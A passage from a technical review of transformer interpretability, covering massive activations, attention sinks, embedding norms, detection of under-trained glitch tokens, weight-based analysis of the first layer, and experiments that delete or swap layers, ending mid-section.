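The vectors of some later tokens also grow very long. In LLaMA-2-7B, this happens to the first full stop in a text, whatever comes before it. Wang and colleagues removed all the attention sublayers from this model and fed in each vocabulary item on its own. Four of the five longest vectors after layer 1 belonged to the full stop, the Chinese full stop, the line break and the start token. These tokens can therefore reach the trigger direction through the MLPs alone, while most other tokens need to be in the first position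 and go through the attention step there.

Sun and colleagues give attention a larger role. In their account, the embeddings of such delimiters are nearly parallel to the normalization gains, so many early heads attend from the delimiter mainly to itself. The delimiter then goes through almost the same transformation as a first token.

The removal experiment shows that the full stop doesn't need this step, but attention must still matter. Without attention, every full stop in a text would have the same vector in this model, so all of their vectors would become long. Only the first one does, so attention to earlier tokens probably stops the others from growing.

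### How training produces the outliers

*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* describes a study of small models trained from scratch, the largest with 380 million parameters, and of saved checkpoints from the Pythia models. Which entries become massive depends on chance. Three training runs of Pythia-410m that differed only in their random seed shared none of their three largest entries. However, these entries are determined early in training. In one run, the eventual top three were already the largest by about step 4,000 of 143,000.

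Later training concentrates the vector's length in fewer entries. Between steps 16,000 and 143,000, the share of the squared norm in the three largest entries rose from 0.55 to 0.99, mainly because the other entries shrank. The researchers could not determine why some large entries stayed large while others collapsed.

Weight decay limits the size of the outliers. In the study's 51-million-parameter model, the peak value was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the decay coefficient, so quadrupling the coefficient about halved the peak. With no decay, the value did not peak within the period observed. Sun and colleagues saw the same effect in a 7-billion-parameter model they trained on 100 billion tokens. Its largest activation was 3,818 with ordinary weight decay and 12,275 without it.

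The optimizer, AdamW, counteracts weight decay by dividing each weight's gradient by that gradient's typical size, so a weak but persistent gradient can still have a large effect. The raw gradients on the weights that produce the massive entries were about a hundredth of the size needed to withstand the decay.

A long first vector may also help training. Many later tokens attend to the first one, so their gradients add up there. Backpropagation through a normalization step shrinks the gradient in proportion to the vector's root mean square, so a long vector reduces the total. When the researchers deleted large entries one at a time, the gradient multiplied by the root mean square stayed between 0.89 and 0.95, close to what this explanation predicts. The explanation accounts for a minimum length but not for where growth stops.

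The gated MLP makes the jump abrupt, but the outliers can form without it. When Sun and colleagues trained models with a purely linear MLP, or with attention sublayers only, the outliers built up over several layers and reached between 600 and 700.

### The link to attention sinks

An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives a large share of attention without being relevant. A head's attention weights must sum to 1, even when none of the tokens contain information useful to that head.

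Massive activations make the first token an easy default target for attention heads. When layer 1 of LLaMA-2-7B increases the length of the first token's vector from 3.49 to 932, the earlier contents become less than half a percent of the total length. After normalization, the vector consists mostly of a few large entries that are nearly the same whatever the token was. Its key therefore hardly varies, so a head can learn queries that match it by default. Some information about the token's identity survives. In one layer 5 head of Qwen2.5-3B, Ruscio and colleagues predicted 91% of the variance in the output's main component from the first token's identity.

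Sinks don't require massive activations. Sun and colleagues trained a model with an extra normalization step on each sublayer's output, which cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 but barely changed the share of heads with a sink (46.0% to 44.7%). When they trained a model to predict only tokens with at least 1,024 others before them, the share of heads with a sink fell to 13.0%, while the largest activation rose to 38,470.

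Existing models nevertheless depend on these values. LLaMA-2-7B produced random text after Wang and colleagues removed the trigger component. When Shi and colleagues blanked out the largest entries of the first token's vector in a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, its score on ARC-C, a multiple-choice science test, fell from 86.7% to 29.1%, close to the score expected from guessing.

### Keeping the outliers out of an average

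If one token's vector in a 20-token prompt is 14 times as long as each of the others, the mean norm is 65% above that of an ordinary token. In a 256-token text, the same outlier raises the mean by only 5%. Two researchers could therefore get different means from the same model just by using prompts of different lengths. It is better to report the first position's norm separately and give the median for the others.

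Delimiters can inflate the average norm of normal tokens even when the first position is left out. Wang and colleagues give this average as 46.88 after layer 1 of LLaMA-2-7B. That is surprisingly high, since first tokens averaged only 3.49 just before that layer's MLP and, according to Sun and colleagues, are of ordinary size until then. If ordinary tokens stay near 3.5, about one full stop or line break with a norm of 932 in every 21 tokens would raise the mean to 47 without affecting the median.

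Ratios also need careful interpretation. In the 51-million-parameter model, the ratio of the largest entry to the median entry kept rising after the largest entry had begun to shrink, because the median was falling faster.

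## What the length of an embedding says about its token

The rows of the embedding table differ in length as a result of training. These differences exist before any block runs, unlike the extreme lengths at the first position, which arise inside the network. Researchers have linked them to how specific a token's usual contexts are and to how often the token occurred in training.

### Length as information gain

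The link to context comes from word vectors that are older than transformers. Skip-gram with negative sampling, the method behind word2vec, learns vectors by predicting which words occur near a given word. Each word w has one vector u_w for its role as the given word and another, v_w, for its role as a neighbour. If training succeeds perfectly, the probability of finding w′ near w is

p(w′ | w) = C · q(w′) · exp(u_w · v_w′),

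where C is a constant and q is a fixed distribution based on word frequencies.

Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022), in *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*, work out what this implies for the length of u_w. They compare the neighbours of w with the words of the text as a whole, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(w) = Σ p(w′ | w) · log( p(w′ | w) / p(w′) ), summed over all w′.

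The information gain of a word w is how much one learns about the nearby words from seeing w. It is zero if words occur near w in the same proportions as in the text overall. In a 17-million-word corpus, it is 0.04 for "the" and 10.24 for "stenella", a genus of dolphins.

Now suppose that some vector u₀ reproduces the overall word frequencies p(w′). A word with u_w = u₀ has a KL divergence of zero, which is the minimum, so for vectors near u₀ the leading term is quadratic:

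2 KL(w) ≈ (u_w − u₀)ᵀ G (u_w − u₀).

G is the covariance matrix of the neighbour vectors, weighted by word frequency. Oyama and colleagues show that in high dimensions the frequency-weighted mean of the word vectors can replace u₀, which training does not produce. The derivation therefore applies to the length of a vector after subtracting the mean and rescaling by G. The plain squared norm tracks information gain only if the mean is short and the neighbour vectors spread about equally in all directions.

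The approximation gets worse as a word's contexts become more specific, as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose two equally common words, A and B, have neighbour vectors +1 and −1, so that G = 1 and u₀ = 0. A word with u = 0.5 has A as its neighbour 73% of the time, so 2 KL is 0.22, close to u² = 0.25. A word with u = 1 has A as its neighbour 88% of the time, so 2 KL is 0.66, while u² is 1.

In real word vectors, the plain squared norm had a nearly linear relationship with the KL divergence (R² = 0.83) across the 1,820 words that occurred more than 1,000 times.

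Rare words are harder to judge, because a word with ten occurrences has an unusual set of neighbours by chance. When Oyama and colleagues shuffled the corpus, which destroys all real associations between words, rare words still had a large KL divergence. After they corrected for this effect, norms became a better guide to meaning. The chance that a random proper noun had a higher score than a random verb rose from 66% to 84%.

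The result also depends on thorough training. With 10 passes over Wikipedia instead of 100, the linear relationship disappeared, and words that occurred fewer than 100 times had shorter vectors instead of longer ones. The result may therefore not hold for language models, which are usually trained on most of their text only once or a few times.

The mathematics extends to any network that ends in a softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, but it describes the vector that enters the softmax. In a transformer, that vector is the final state, many blocks after the embedding. Oyama and colleagues tested final states from four language models on 2,000 sentences and found much weaker fits, with an R² of 0.56 for RoBERTa, 0.18 for BERT, 0.11 for Llama 2 and 0.05 for GPT-2. Rescaling by G raised R² for GPT-2 to 0.43 but lowered it for BERT to almost zero. Normalization may partly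 explain the weak fits, since GPT-2 and Llama 2 normalize the final state before computing scores, which removes most differences in length.

They did not test the input table of any language model. The theory would apply most directly to the input table of a model with no blocks and no normalization, where the embedding itself enters the softmax. In a full-sized model, information gain plausibly influences embedding length, but nobody has derived this relationship.

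### Frequency, weight decay and shared tables

Rare tokens tend to have specific contexts, so information gain predicts that they have longer embeddings. In GPT-2 small they do, on average. The opposite is true in OLMo v1.7, an open model with public training data. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) compared the length of each token's embedding in OLMo with the number of times the token occurred in training. The rarest tokens had the shortest embeddings, and the correlation was strong over the whole range of frequencies.

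Differences in training can account for much of this conflict. Many models, including OLMo, have separate tables for input and output. A row of the input table then receives a gradient only when its token occurs in the text. Weight decay, however, can shrink every row slightly at every step. If a token never occurs, its row only shrinks, and after T steps with learning rate η and decay coefficient λ, the fraction left is

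(1 − ηλ)ᵀ ≈ exp(−ηλT), where the superscript T is the number of steps.

With a learning rate of η = 0.0003 and weight decay of λ = 0.1, an embedding row that receives no gradient shrinks to about 5% of its starting length after 100,000 steps. Without weight decay, the row keeps its starting length, which is typically also short.

Embedding lengths vary with how developers apply weight decay. Pythia's training code applies it only to weights that the current text uses, so the rows of unused tokens stay short without approaching zero. The first version of OLMo had no weight decay on its embeddings, and Land and Bartolo had to use the output table to find its unused tokens. Version 1.7 applies weight decay to its embeddings, and the norms for unused tokens are close to zero.

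GPT-2 and Gemma instead have tied embeddings, with a single table for both input and output. Every training step uses every row to compute the output probabilities, so even a token that never occurs receives updates, all of which lower its score. Unused tokens receive nearly the same updates, so their rows end up pointing in a similar direction, though their lengths can vary. In GPT-2 small, one of the 20 longest rows belongs to "BuyableInstoreAndOnline", a string from the code of a bridal shop's website. Land and Bartolo confirmed that its fragment "InstoreAndOnline" is under-trained in two larger GPT-2 models.

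When a model uses the same embedding table for input and output, the length of a token's row also affects the output, because the token's score is the dot product of its row with the final state. Without its transformer blocks, GPT-2 small would usually predict the current token again, since a row generally has its largest dot product with itself, except when a longer row points in almost the same direction and gets a higher score.

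In the embedding table of gpt-oss, the open-weight model OpenAI released in 2025, very short rows are good evidence of unused tokens, but long rows have no single interpretation. According to *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, about 936 tokens have norms near 2. They include reserved tokens and bytes that never occur in valid text, so weight decay has probably shrunk their rows. Tokens with norms above 200 include common ones such as "The" and "code", but also Chinese gambling advertisements and fragments of Abkhaz, a language of the Caucasus. Frequency could explain the length of "The", and information gain could explain that of the advertisements, but neither explains both.

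### Finding under-trained tokens

Tokens that rarely or never appeared in a model's training data can cause strange behaviour, and researchers call them glitch tokens. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", which some models cannot repeat. Glitch tokens exist because developers often build the tokenizer from one collection of text and train the model on another, so a string can be frequent enough in the tokenizer's text to become a token but almost absent from the model's. In the StarCoder2 tokenizer, Land and Bartolo traced several long under-trained tokens to a single document that repeats a variant of "Lorem ipsum".

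To find under-trained tokens, they first remove tokens that ordinary text can never produce and tokens that are only part of a character. They then rank the rest. If the model has separate input and output tables, they rank tokens by the norm of the input row. If the tables are tied, they use the cosine distance between each row and the average row of tokens known to be unused. Finally, they test the most suspicious 2% with three repetitive prompts that would lead a model to output almost any normal token. They count a token as under-trained if its probability stays below 1% in all three.

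| Model | Input and output tables | Tokens tested | Confirmed | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.7B | separate | 993 | 14 | 1.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | separate | 639 | 20 | 3.1% |
| GPT-2 XL | tied | 999 | 67 | 6.7% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | separate | 637 | 53 | 8.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | separate | 2,540 | 556 | 22% |
| Gemma 2B | tied | 5,117 | 3,161 | 62% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | separate | 2,966 | 2,450 | 83% |

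A low hit rate may mean that a model has few under-trained tokens, not that the ranking failed. Pythia's developers trained the model and its tokenizer on the same data, so few of its tokens were under-trained. OLMo v1.7 uses the same tokenizer but different training data, and the search by norm confirmed 175 of 993 tokens as under-trained.

Land and Bartolo ran the prompts on all 49,575 eligible tokens in OLMo's vocabulary to find out how many failing tokens the norm ranking had missed. Only 191 tokens failed, and 92% of them were in the shortest 2% of rows. Length identified these tokens almost as well as direction did. Ranking by cosine distance in the output table found 177 tokens in OLMo and 63 in Mistral 7B, where ranking by norm found 53.

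Glitch tokens can also be detected by how uncertain the model is when it has to repeat them. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) measures this uncertainty as the entropy of the model's prediction and uses gradients to find nearby tokens with higher entropy. Across ten models, with 1,000 tokens tested in each, it found an average of 612 glitch tokens, while Land and Bartolo's method found 554. In Qwen2.5-7B, all 1,000 tokens tested with each method were glitch tokens. In Llama 2 7B, *GlitchMiner* found 319 and the older method only 100, so many tokens that this model cannot repeat have embeddings that do not stand out.

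Glitch tokens remain common in recent models. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, October 2026) reported that Llama 3.1 8B failed at least one of three tasks on 17% of its vocabulary, and Qwen3.8-27B on 12%. The tasks were repeating a token, spelling it and counting its characters. Spelling and counting are hard even for some well-trained tokens, so these figures are not comparable with the 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary that Land and Bartolo typically found.

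Tang and colleagues also repaired many of these tokens without changing the model, by replacing each glitch token with a sequence of normal tokens that spells the same string. One model described "fortawesome", a single token, as a fort-building game. When it received "fort awesome" as separate tokens, it correctly described an icon library. Across ten models, the best replacement sequences fixed 85% of glitch tokens. The models could therefore handle most of the strings, and the problem was specific to the single-token form. The repair does not show whether the embedding row or the later processing of that row was at fault.

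### Whether the first block can read the length

A researcher can learn something about a token from the norm of its embedding row even if the model doesn't use that norm. In a model with rotary positions, the attention heads in layer 0 receive almost the same input from two rows that differ only in length, because normalization removes scale.

GPT-2 is different because it adds a position vector to the token's embedding before normalizing. Doubling the embedding then turns the sum towards the embedding and away from the position vector, and normalization preserves that change in direction.

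Sublayers can also detect an embedding's length after the first write to the residual stream. A layer 0 attention head reads the normalized embedding, so lengthening the embedding doesn't change what the head writes, but it does change the direction of the sum of the two. If the write has norm 20 and is perpendicular to the embedding, the cosine similarity between the sum and the embedding is 0.05 for an embedding of norm 1 and 0.10 for an embedding of norm 2. In a sequential block, the layer 0 MLP could detect this difference, while in a parallel block, the first sublayers that could detect it are in layer 1.

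The remaining exception is the small constant under RMSNorm's square root, usually written ε (epsilon). With gains of 1, the full formula is

Norm(x) = x / √(m + ε), where m = ‖x‖² / n is the mean square of the n entries.

The root mean square of the result is √(m / (m + ε)), which is almost exactly 1 as long as m is much larger than ε. For very short embeddings it is not. The start token of Mistral 7B v0.3 has an embedding of norm 0.14, according to Ruscio and colleagues, and the model's width is 4,096. Therefore

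m = 0.14² / 4,096 ≈ 4.8 × 10⁻⁶.

Developers usually set ε to 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶. With ε = 10⁻⁵, about twice m, the normalized vector has a root mean square of √(4.8 / 14.8) ≈ 0.57, which is 43% below the standard size. With ε = 10⁻⁶, the root mean square is 0.91, or 9% below. The start token's embedding in Llama 3.2 3B, with a norm of 1.13 and a width of 3,072, would be only about 1% below even with the larger ε.

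The heads in Mistral's layer 0 could therefore respond to length if ε = 10⁻⁵. Doubling a row's norm from 0.14 to 0.28 would raise the size of their input from 0.57 to 0.81, a 42% increase. The same doubling in Llama 3.2 3B would raise it by less than 1%. The effect is large for rows shorter than about √(nε), which is 0.20 in a model of Mistral's width, and fades quickly above that.

This has little practical importance for the start token itself. Its embedding is the same in every text, so its length carries no information about the text, and training could have adjusted the weights to make up for the shortfall. The effect could matter more if ordinary tokens in Mistral also have very short rows, but the measurements by Ruscio and colleagues do not cover those tokens. The effect is confined to the very start of the network, because after layer 0 the start token's vector has a norm of 6.02,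 which makes m nearly 900 times as large as ε.

Epsilon may also affect how a model handles unused tokens. Suppose weight decay has reduced an unused token's embedding, of width 4,096, to a norm of 0.01. With ε = 10⁻⁵, layer 0 receives it at 5% of the standard size, which is close to zero. Without ε, normalization would scale up what remained of the random starting values to full size, and layer 0 would process an arbitrary direction as if it were an ordinary token.

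### How much a token contributes through attention

Length matters again when an attention head combines information from several tokens, but what counts there is the length of a different vector. Researchers often use attention weights to judge which tokens a head draws on. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, build on their earlier argument that the weights alone are not enough. If M is the product of a head's value and output matrices and αᵢⱼ is the attention weight from position i to position j, the contribution of token j is the vector αᵢⱼ · M · Norm(xⱼ), and its size is

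αᵢⱼ · ‖M · Norm(xⱼ)‖.

A token with an attention weight of 0.9 and a transformed vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.09 to the head's output. A token with a weight of 0.1 and a transformed vector of length 2 adds one of length 0.2. The first token has nine times the weight in the head's attention map but contributes less than half as much to the output. An attention sink can therefore receive most of a head's attention and still add very little.

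In layer 0, the transformed length depends mainly on the direction of the embedding, because normalization has already removed the original length. A token with a long embedding contributes more only if the embedding also points in a direction that M amplifies. Mistral's start token is again an exception, because with ε = 10⁻⁵ every head's transformed vector for that token would be 43% shorter than expected from the embedding's direction alone.

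Kobayashi and colleagues extend the method to the MLP. This is harder because a nonlinear function of a sum is not the sum of its values for each term, so there is no unique way to divide the output among the tokens. They use integrated gradients, which tracks how the output changes as the input goes from zero to its actual value and assigns each token a share of that change. The shares add up exactly to the MLP's activations.

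They then compared maps of token contributions before and after each component, scoring the change as 1 minus the maps' rank correlation. In GPT-2, the average change was 0.15 for the MLPs and 0.38 for the normalization steps, and the MLPs with the largest effect were in the early layers. An MLP cannot move information between positions, but it can change how much of the information that attention has gathered remains in the result.

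The method measures the size of each contribution separately, so it can overstate the importance of contributions that cancel each other. If two tokens contribute long vectors in opposite directions, both would get high scores even if the vectors summed to nearly zero.

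## What the weights of the first layer compute

The norms measure how much layer 0 adds to a token's vector. Researchers can find out what the layer computes by examining its weights, without running any text through the model.

Layer 0 is the easiest layer to read in this way because one can list all its possible inputs. In GPT-2 small, the input at each position is one of 50,257 token embeddings plus one of 1,024 position vectors, for about 51 million combinations. The input to layer 1 also contains information that layer 0's attention heads moved from earlier tokens, so it depends on the whole preceding text and no such list is possible.

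### Where the first attention heads look

In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) split the pre-softmax attention scores in layer 0 of GPT-2 small into separate contributions from tokens and positions.

Let e be a token embedding and p a position vector, with i for the current position and j for the position the head might attend to. Apart from the division by the standard deviation, the steps of normalization use fixed numbers, so one can merge them into the head's query and key matrices. The head then in effect receives (eᵢ + pᵢ)/σᵢ, where σᵢ is the standard deviation of the entries of eᵢ + pᵢ. Multiplying the query by the key gives six terms:

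sᵢⱼ = (eᵢWeⱼ + pᵢWpⱼ + pᵢWeⱼ + eᵢWpⱼ) / (σᵢσⱼ) + (beⱼ + bpⱼ) / σⱼ

W is the product of the merged query and key matrices, and b comes from the query bias. The key bias drops out because it adds the same amount to every position's score, which does not change the attention weights. The formula involves no approximation.

| Term | What it depends on | What the weights show |
|---|---|---|
| eᵢWeⱼ | both tokens | some heads favour tokens that often come just before the current one |
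| pᵢWpⱼ | both positions | a wave that is high for nearby positions |
| bpⱼ | the earlier position | a nearly straight line that rises towards the current position |
| beⱼ | the earlier token | higher scores for rare tokens in several heads |
| pᵢWeⱼ and eᵢWpⱼ | one token and one position | little effect |

The first term could help to assemble split words. Kamoda and colleagues fixed the current token and computed this term for all 50,257 possible earlier tokens. When the current token is "iens", " sap" scores highest in head 7 and "Al" second highest, completing "sapiens" and "Aliens". The highest-scoring token is "Tok" for "yo" and " Albert" for " Einstein". The head therefore links the parts of names as well as fragments of words.

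To check whether these examples were typical, they compared the scores with how often each pair of tokens occurs in a large collection of web text. They used AUROC, which is roughly the chance that a token that does precede the current one outscores a token that does not. Random guessing gives 0.5. Head 7 reached 0.88, head 11 reached 0.81 and head 6 reached 0.79, but five of the twelve heads were below 0.5 or close to it. Head 1, at 0.40, mostly gives its highest score to another copy of the same token. A head like this attends largely to the current token, so its output contains little information about the context.

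The two position terms favour nearby tokens. This preference isn't built into GPT-2, so the model must have learned it in training. After the softmax, the rising line dominates and the wave almost disappears. Kamoda and colleagues checked this prediction on real text at position 500. Head 7 attended mostly to the nearest tokens, as its position terms predict. Head 1 attended mainly to the token at position 500 itself, because its token term is much larger than its position terms.

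Together, these terms let a head attend to a token that is nearby and likely to belong to the same word. They don't explain how a head avoids joining tokens that are already whole words, a question Kamoda and colleagues leave open. The formula also covers only where a head attends, not whether later layers use what it copies.

Rare tokens have longer embeddings in GPT-2 small, but normalization removes nearly all of that difference. In head 7, the term beⱼ still has a rank correlation of −0.68 with token frequency, so the heads can detect how rare a token is from the direction of its embedding.

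### The unusual first position

Most of GPT-2's position vectors have about the same variance, but the first has an exceptionally high variance. This matters because σⱼ divides every term in the score for position j.

Suppose two positions both have a score of −40 before the division by σⱼ, and σⱼ is 1 at one and 5 at the other. Their scores become −40 and −8. GPT-2 small then divides by 8, the square root of the head's width, which gives −5 and −1. The difference is 4, so the position with the larger σⱼ gets e⁴ ≈ 55 times as much attention. A large variance thus raises a negative score. Kamoda and colleagues found that the position score at the first token is negative.

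In GPT-2, the position table may be what makes the first token an attention sink. In the Llama models, by contrast, the first token's vector becomes extreme only after an MLP has acted on it. The effect in GPT-2 depends on the attention head and on the length of the text, since the scores of nearby tokens can overtake the first token's score as the text gets longer.

The large position vector at the first position leaves the token's own embedding with a smaller share of the normalized input than it has elsewhere. The heads therefore receive a weaker signal about which token is at that position.

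The last position vector has unusually low variance, probably because training hardly adjusted it. GPT-2 accepts at most 1,024 tokens, so it was never trained to make a prediction from the last position.

### The effective embedding

In GPT-2, the layer 0 MLP is harder to interpret than the attention heads because its input includes their output, which varies with the text. Computing an effective embedding for such a model requires deciding how to handle attention.

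The simplest choice is to remove it. For each token t in the vocabulary:

1. Take the token's embedding eₜ, without a position vector.
2. Set the output of the layer 0 attention heads to zero.
3. Compute the MLP's output, mₜ = MLP₀(Norm(eₜ)).
4. Add it to the embedding: E(t) = eₜ + mₜ.

E(t) is the effective embedding, and a researcher who studies a later layer can use it wherever a formula calls for the raw embedding.

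Published versions differ slightly. *Improving Transformers with Dynamically Composable Multi-Head Attention* (2024) keeps eₜ in the sum, and *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) uses mₜ alone. If mₜ is much longer than eₜ, the two versions point in almost the same direction. Another option is to let the token attend fully to itself in every head, which preserves the contribution of heads like head 1.

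To justify dropping eₜ, McDougall and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on 3,000 documents and subtracted the raw embedding from the residual stream just after the first MLP. The model's average loss, a measure of prediction error, fell from 3.047 to 3.044. Later layers apparently get almost all the token information they use from what layer 0 adds to the residual stream, even though the raw embedding is normally still there.

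A plausible explanation is that GPT-2 uses the same table for input and output embeddings, so a raw embedding left in the residual stream pushes the model towards predicting the current token again. If the MLP writes the token's identity in other directions, later layers can distinguish the current token from a prediction of the next one.

### How the choice of embedding changes the reading of a head

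Researchers usually apply two tests to a later attention head. The first asks what the head writes when it attends to token t. It multiplies the token's vector by W_OV, the product of the head's value and output matrices, and then by the unembedding W_U to get a score for every possible next token:

scores = W_U · W_OV · E(t)

If t ranks near the top, the head copies it. The second test uses W_QK, the product of the query and key matrices, to find which tokens the head would attend to from a given token.

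The raw table is the natural input for both tests when a model has no MLPs, and *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) uses it this way. Using the raw table can give the wrong answer if the model has MLPs.

Take a toy model whose vectors have four entries. The embedding of "Mary" is (1, 0, 0, 0) and that of "John" is (0, 1, 0, 0). The first MLP adds (0, 0, 10, 0) for "Mary" and (0, 0, 0, 10) for "John". A later head scores a query q against a key k as

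q₃k₃ + q₄k₄ + 2(q₁k₂ + q₂k₁).

The first two products detect a repeated name. The rest is a leftover that does no useful work. After RMSNorm with gains of 1, the scores are:

| Vectors used | "Mary" against "Mary" | "Mary" against "John" |
|---|---|---|
| Raw embeddings | 0 | 8 |
| Effective embeddings | 3.96 | 0.08 |

With the effective embeddings, this head would give the matching name about 98% of its attention if the two names were the only candidates and it applied no further scaling. The raw embeddings wrongly suggest that the head avoids repeated names. Normalization makes the raw test more misleading because it scales the short embedding up to full size. In the running model, the first two entries would be ten times smaller when they reached the head.

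In GPT-2 small, head 0 of layer 3 attends to earlier copies of the current token. McDougall and colleagues found that the head's weights match identical tokens much better when the query is an effective embedding than when it is a row of the raw embedding table.

### Name movers and copy suppression

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) contains the best-known use of layer 0's output in such a test. In the paper, GPT-2 small completes sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. Each sentence stops just before the recipient's name. If John is giving Mary a drink, the right answer is "Mary". Three heads in layers 9 and 10, called name movers, appeared to copy that name to the end of the sentence.

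Wang and colleagues tested whether these heads copy names in general. They took the residual stream at each name just after the first MLP, multiplied it by the head's W_OV, applied the final normalization and the unembedding, and checked whether the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. It was in more than 95% of 1,000 samples for each of the three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads lower the scores of names. When Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of W_OV, the name was in the top five 98% of the time for these two heads, compared with 12% for an average head.

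This test is only partly weight-based. Wang and colleagues ran layer 0, including its attention, on whole sentences, so the vector at a name could contain some context. They also compared the name movers only with other heads, so the test doesn't show how much worse the name movers would have scored on raw embeddings.

McDougall and colleagues worked from the weights alone. They studied head 7 of layer 10, one of the two heads that lower the scores of names, and found that it lowers the scores of words of all kinds. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers give "love" a high score as the next word because it has already appeared. The head attends back to "love" and lowers that word's score, which makes the correct word, "war", more likely.

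When the head's output was computed for every token's effective embedding, the token itself was among the ten that the head lowered most for 84.70% of the vocabulary. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". On real text, the figure was 78.24% when the head attended strongly to a token, so the weights predicted the head's behaviour fairly well.

The attention head has to compare a token the model is about to predict with a token already in the text, so McDougall and colleagues tested it with rows of the unembedding as queries and effective embeddings as keys. For 95.72% of tokens, the best match was the token itself. The match was much weaker when they used effective embeddings as both queries and keys.

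GPT-2 uses the same table for embedding and unembedding, so this amounts to using raw rows on one side and effective embeddings on the other. The layer 3 head needs the effective embedding as its query because it attends to copies of the current token, while the layer 10 head needs the raw row because it attends to copies of the predicted token. This fits the idea that layer 0 separates the two meanings of each row in the shared table, but two heads in one small model are not enough to establish it.

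### Tests across many heads and models

In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) extended the first kind of test to 20 relations and six models with up to 70 billion parameters. For the relation "country to capital", they listed pairs such as France and Paris and counted how often the capital was among a head's highest-scoring tokens for the country. They classified a head as implementing a relation if it succeeded on at least 15% of the pairs.

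They then ran the models to see whether the heads behaved as predicted. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between the weight-based score and the head's actual output was between 0.71 and 0.95 for most relations. It was lower for a few, and for "word to last letter" it fell from 0.67 to 0.36 when the head could also attend to the rest of the prompt. Switching off the heads with the highest "country to capital" scores reduced accuracy on questions about capitals from 97% to 0%, while switching off random heads reduced it only to 95%.

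A list of a head's highest-scoring token pairs may mostly reflect which tokens have long embeddings rather than what the head does, because longer vectors produce larger scores. Elhelo and Geva instead looked for the tokens whose vectors W_OV lengthens most relative to their original length. In GPT-2 XL, the pairs found this way had almost no overlap with the highest-scoring pairs.

Here too, the results depended on the input, and the best input differed between models. Elhelo and Geva applied the first MLP to the embeddings in five of the models, but got better results without it in Llama 3.1 70B. *Improving Transformers with Dynamically Composable Multi-Head Attention* reports that, in its own model, the first MLP's output gave better results than the raw embedding. The effective embedding may work especially well in GPT-2 because of the shared table.

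### How far one can trust the weights

A large weight isn't necessarily useful. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes a one-layer transformer with no normalization, which makes its weights unusually easy to read. The largest direct connection from the token "IN" favours "utions" as the next token, but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so the connection only makes predictions worse. It probably exists because the model has to fit many connections into vectors of 256 entries. Connections of every size included both useful and harmful ones.

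Contributions from different connections can also cancel each other. In the same model, one MLP component responds to line breaks, yet its largest positive input weights come from position vectors. Position information arriving through attention offsets these direct contributions, so the total stays roughly constant. Anyone who read only the direct weights would wrongly conclude that the component tracks position. Kamoda and colleagues reduce this risk by adding up the position terms and checking the result against real text. However, a single pair such as " sap" and "iens" is weak evidence without statistics for the whole vocabulary.

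Normalization is also harder to handle beyond layer 0. In layer 0, σ depends only on one token and one position, so Kamoda and colleagues could compute it exactly. In layer 10, it depends on everything the earlier layers have written, so McDougall and colleagues instead gave every query and key the same length. This has little effect on their test of what the head writes, because the test uses ranks, and multiplying all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change their order. But in a real run, other material in the stream takes up part of the normalized vector and can change which token ranks first.

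McDougall and colleagues measured how much this simplification loses. They took the cases in which the layer 10 head was most useful and kept only the part of each key input that lies along the token's effective embedding. The head's attention to these tokens, which had averaged 0.21, fell by a median of 0.09. They then repeated this, replacing the effective embedding with the vector the token would have on reaching layer 10 if every earlier head could attend only to the token itself and the start token. The median drop was 0.06. Some of what the head uses must therefore come from layers 1 to 9 processing the token on its own, and some from context.

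Removing attention from layer 0 is least realistic for words split into several tokens. Without attention, "gon" has the same effective embedding in "Muskegon" as in any other word. In the full model, heads like head 7 may already have added information from the preceding fragment before the MLP runs. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by using only single-token names.

Most of the detailed results come from GPT-2 small. McDougall and colleagues found similar heads in GPT-2 Medium and weaker ones in Pythia, which has separate input and output tables. The six-term formula does not carry over to newer models such as Llama 3, which have no position vectors or query bias. Every term containing p or b disappears, leaving only the comparison between tokens, and rotary embeddings make that comparison depend on the distance between them.

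## What breaks when the first layer is removed, and what it can do alone

The weights of layer 0 show what the layer can compute, but not how much the rest of the model depends on it. Researchers have tested this dependence by deleting the layer and seeing what fails. They have also switched off nearly everything in a model except a small set of weights, many of them in layer 0, to see what those weights can predict alone.

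### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad and colleagues tested each layer of their models in two ways. In one test, they deleted the layer, so the residual stream passed unchanged from the previous layer to the next. In the other, they swapped the layer with an adjacent one, so both still ran but in the wrong order. They used 16 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families. They ran the tests on a million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of training data.

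Deleting a layer or swapping two neighbouring layers usually had surprisingly little effect. Without retraining, the models kept between 72% and 95% of their original top predictions. In the middle layers, swapping two neighbours did less harm than deleting a single layer.

Deleting layer 0 or swapping it with layer 1 was catastrophic in every model, whatever its size or family. The resulting predictions had high entropy, with probability spread over many tokens instead of concentrated on one wrong token. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models, though the predictions of GPT-2 models mostly stayed the same.

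This result is why Lad and colleagues call layer 0 an extension of the embedding. In their account, layer 0 moves each token's vector from the directions used in the embedding table to those used in the rest of the residual stream, and without it the later layers cannot identify the current token. The swap result fits this account, because after a swap layer 1 runs first, on the raw embedding, and layer 0 then receives the embedding mixed with layer 1's output.

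### The four-stage hypothesis

The same study proposes that language models work in four stages:

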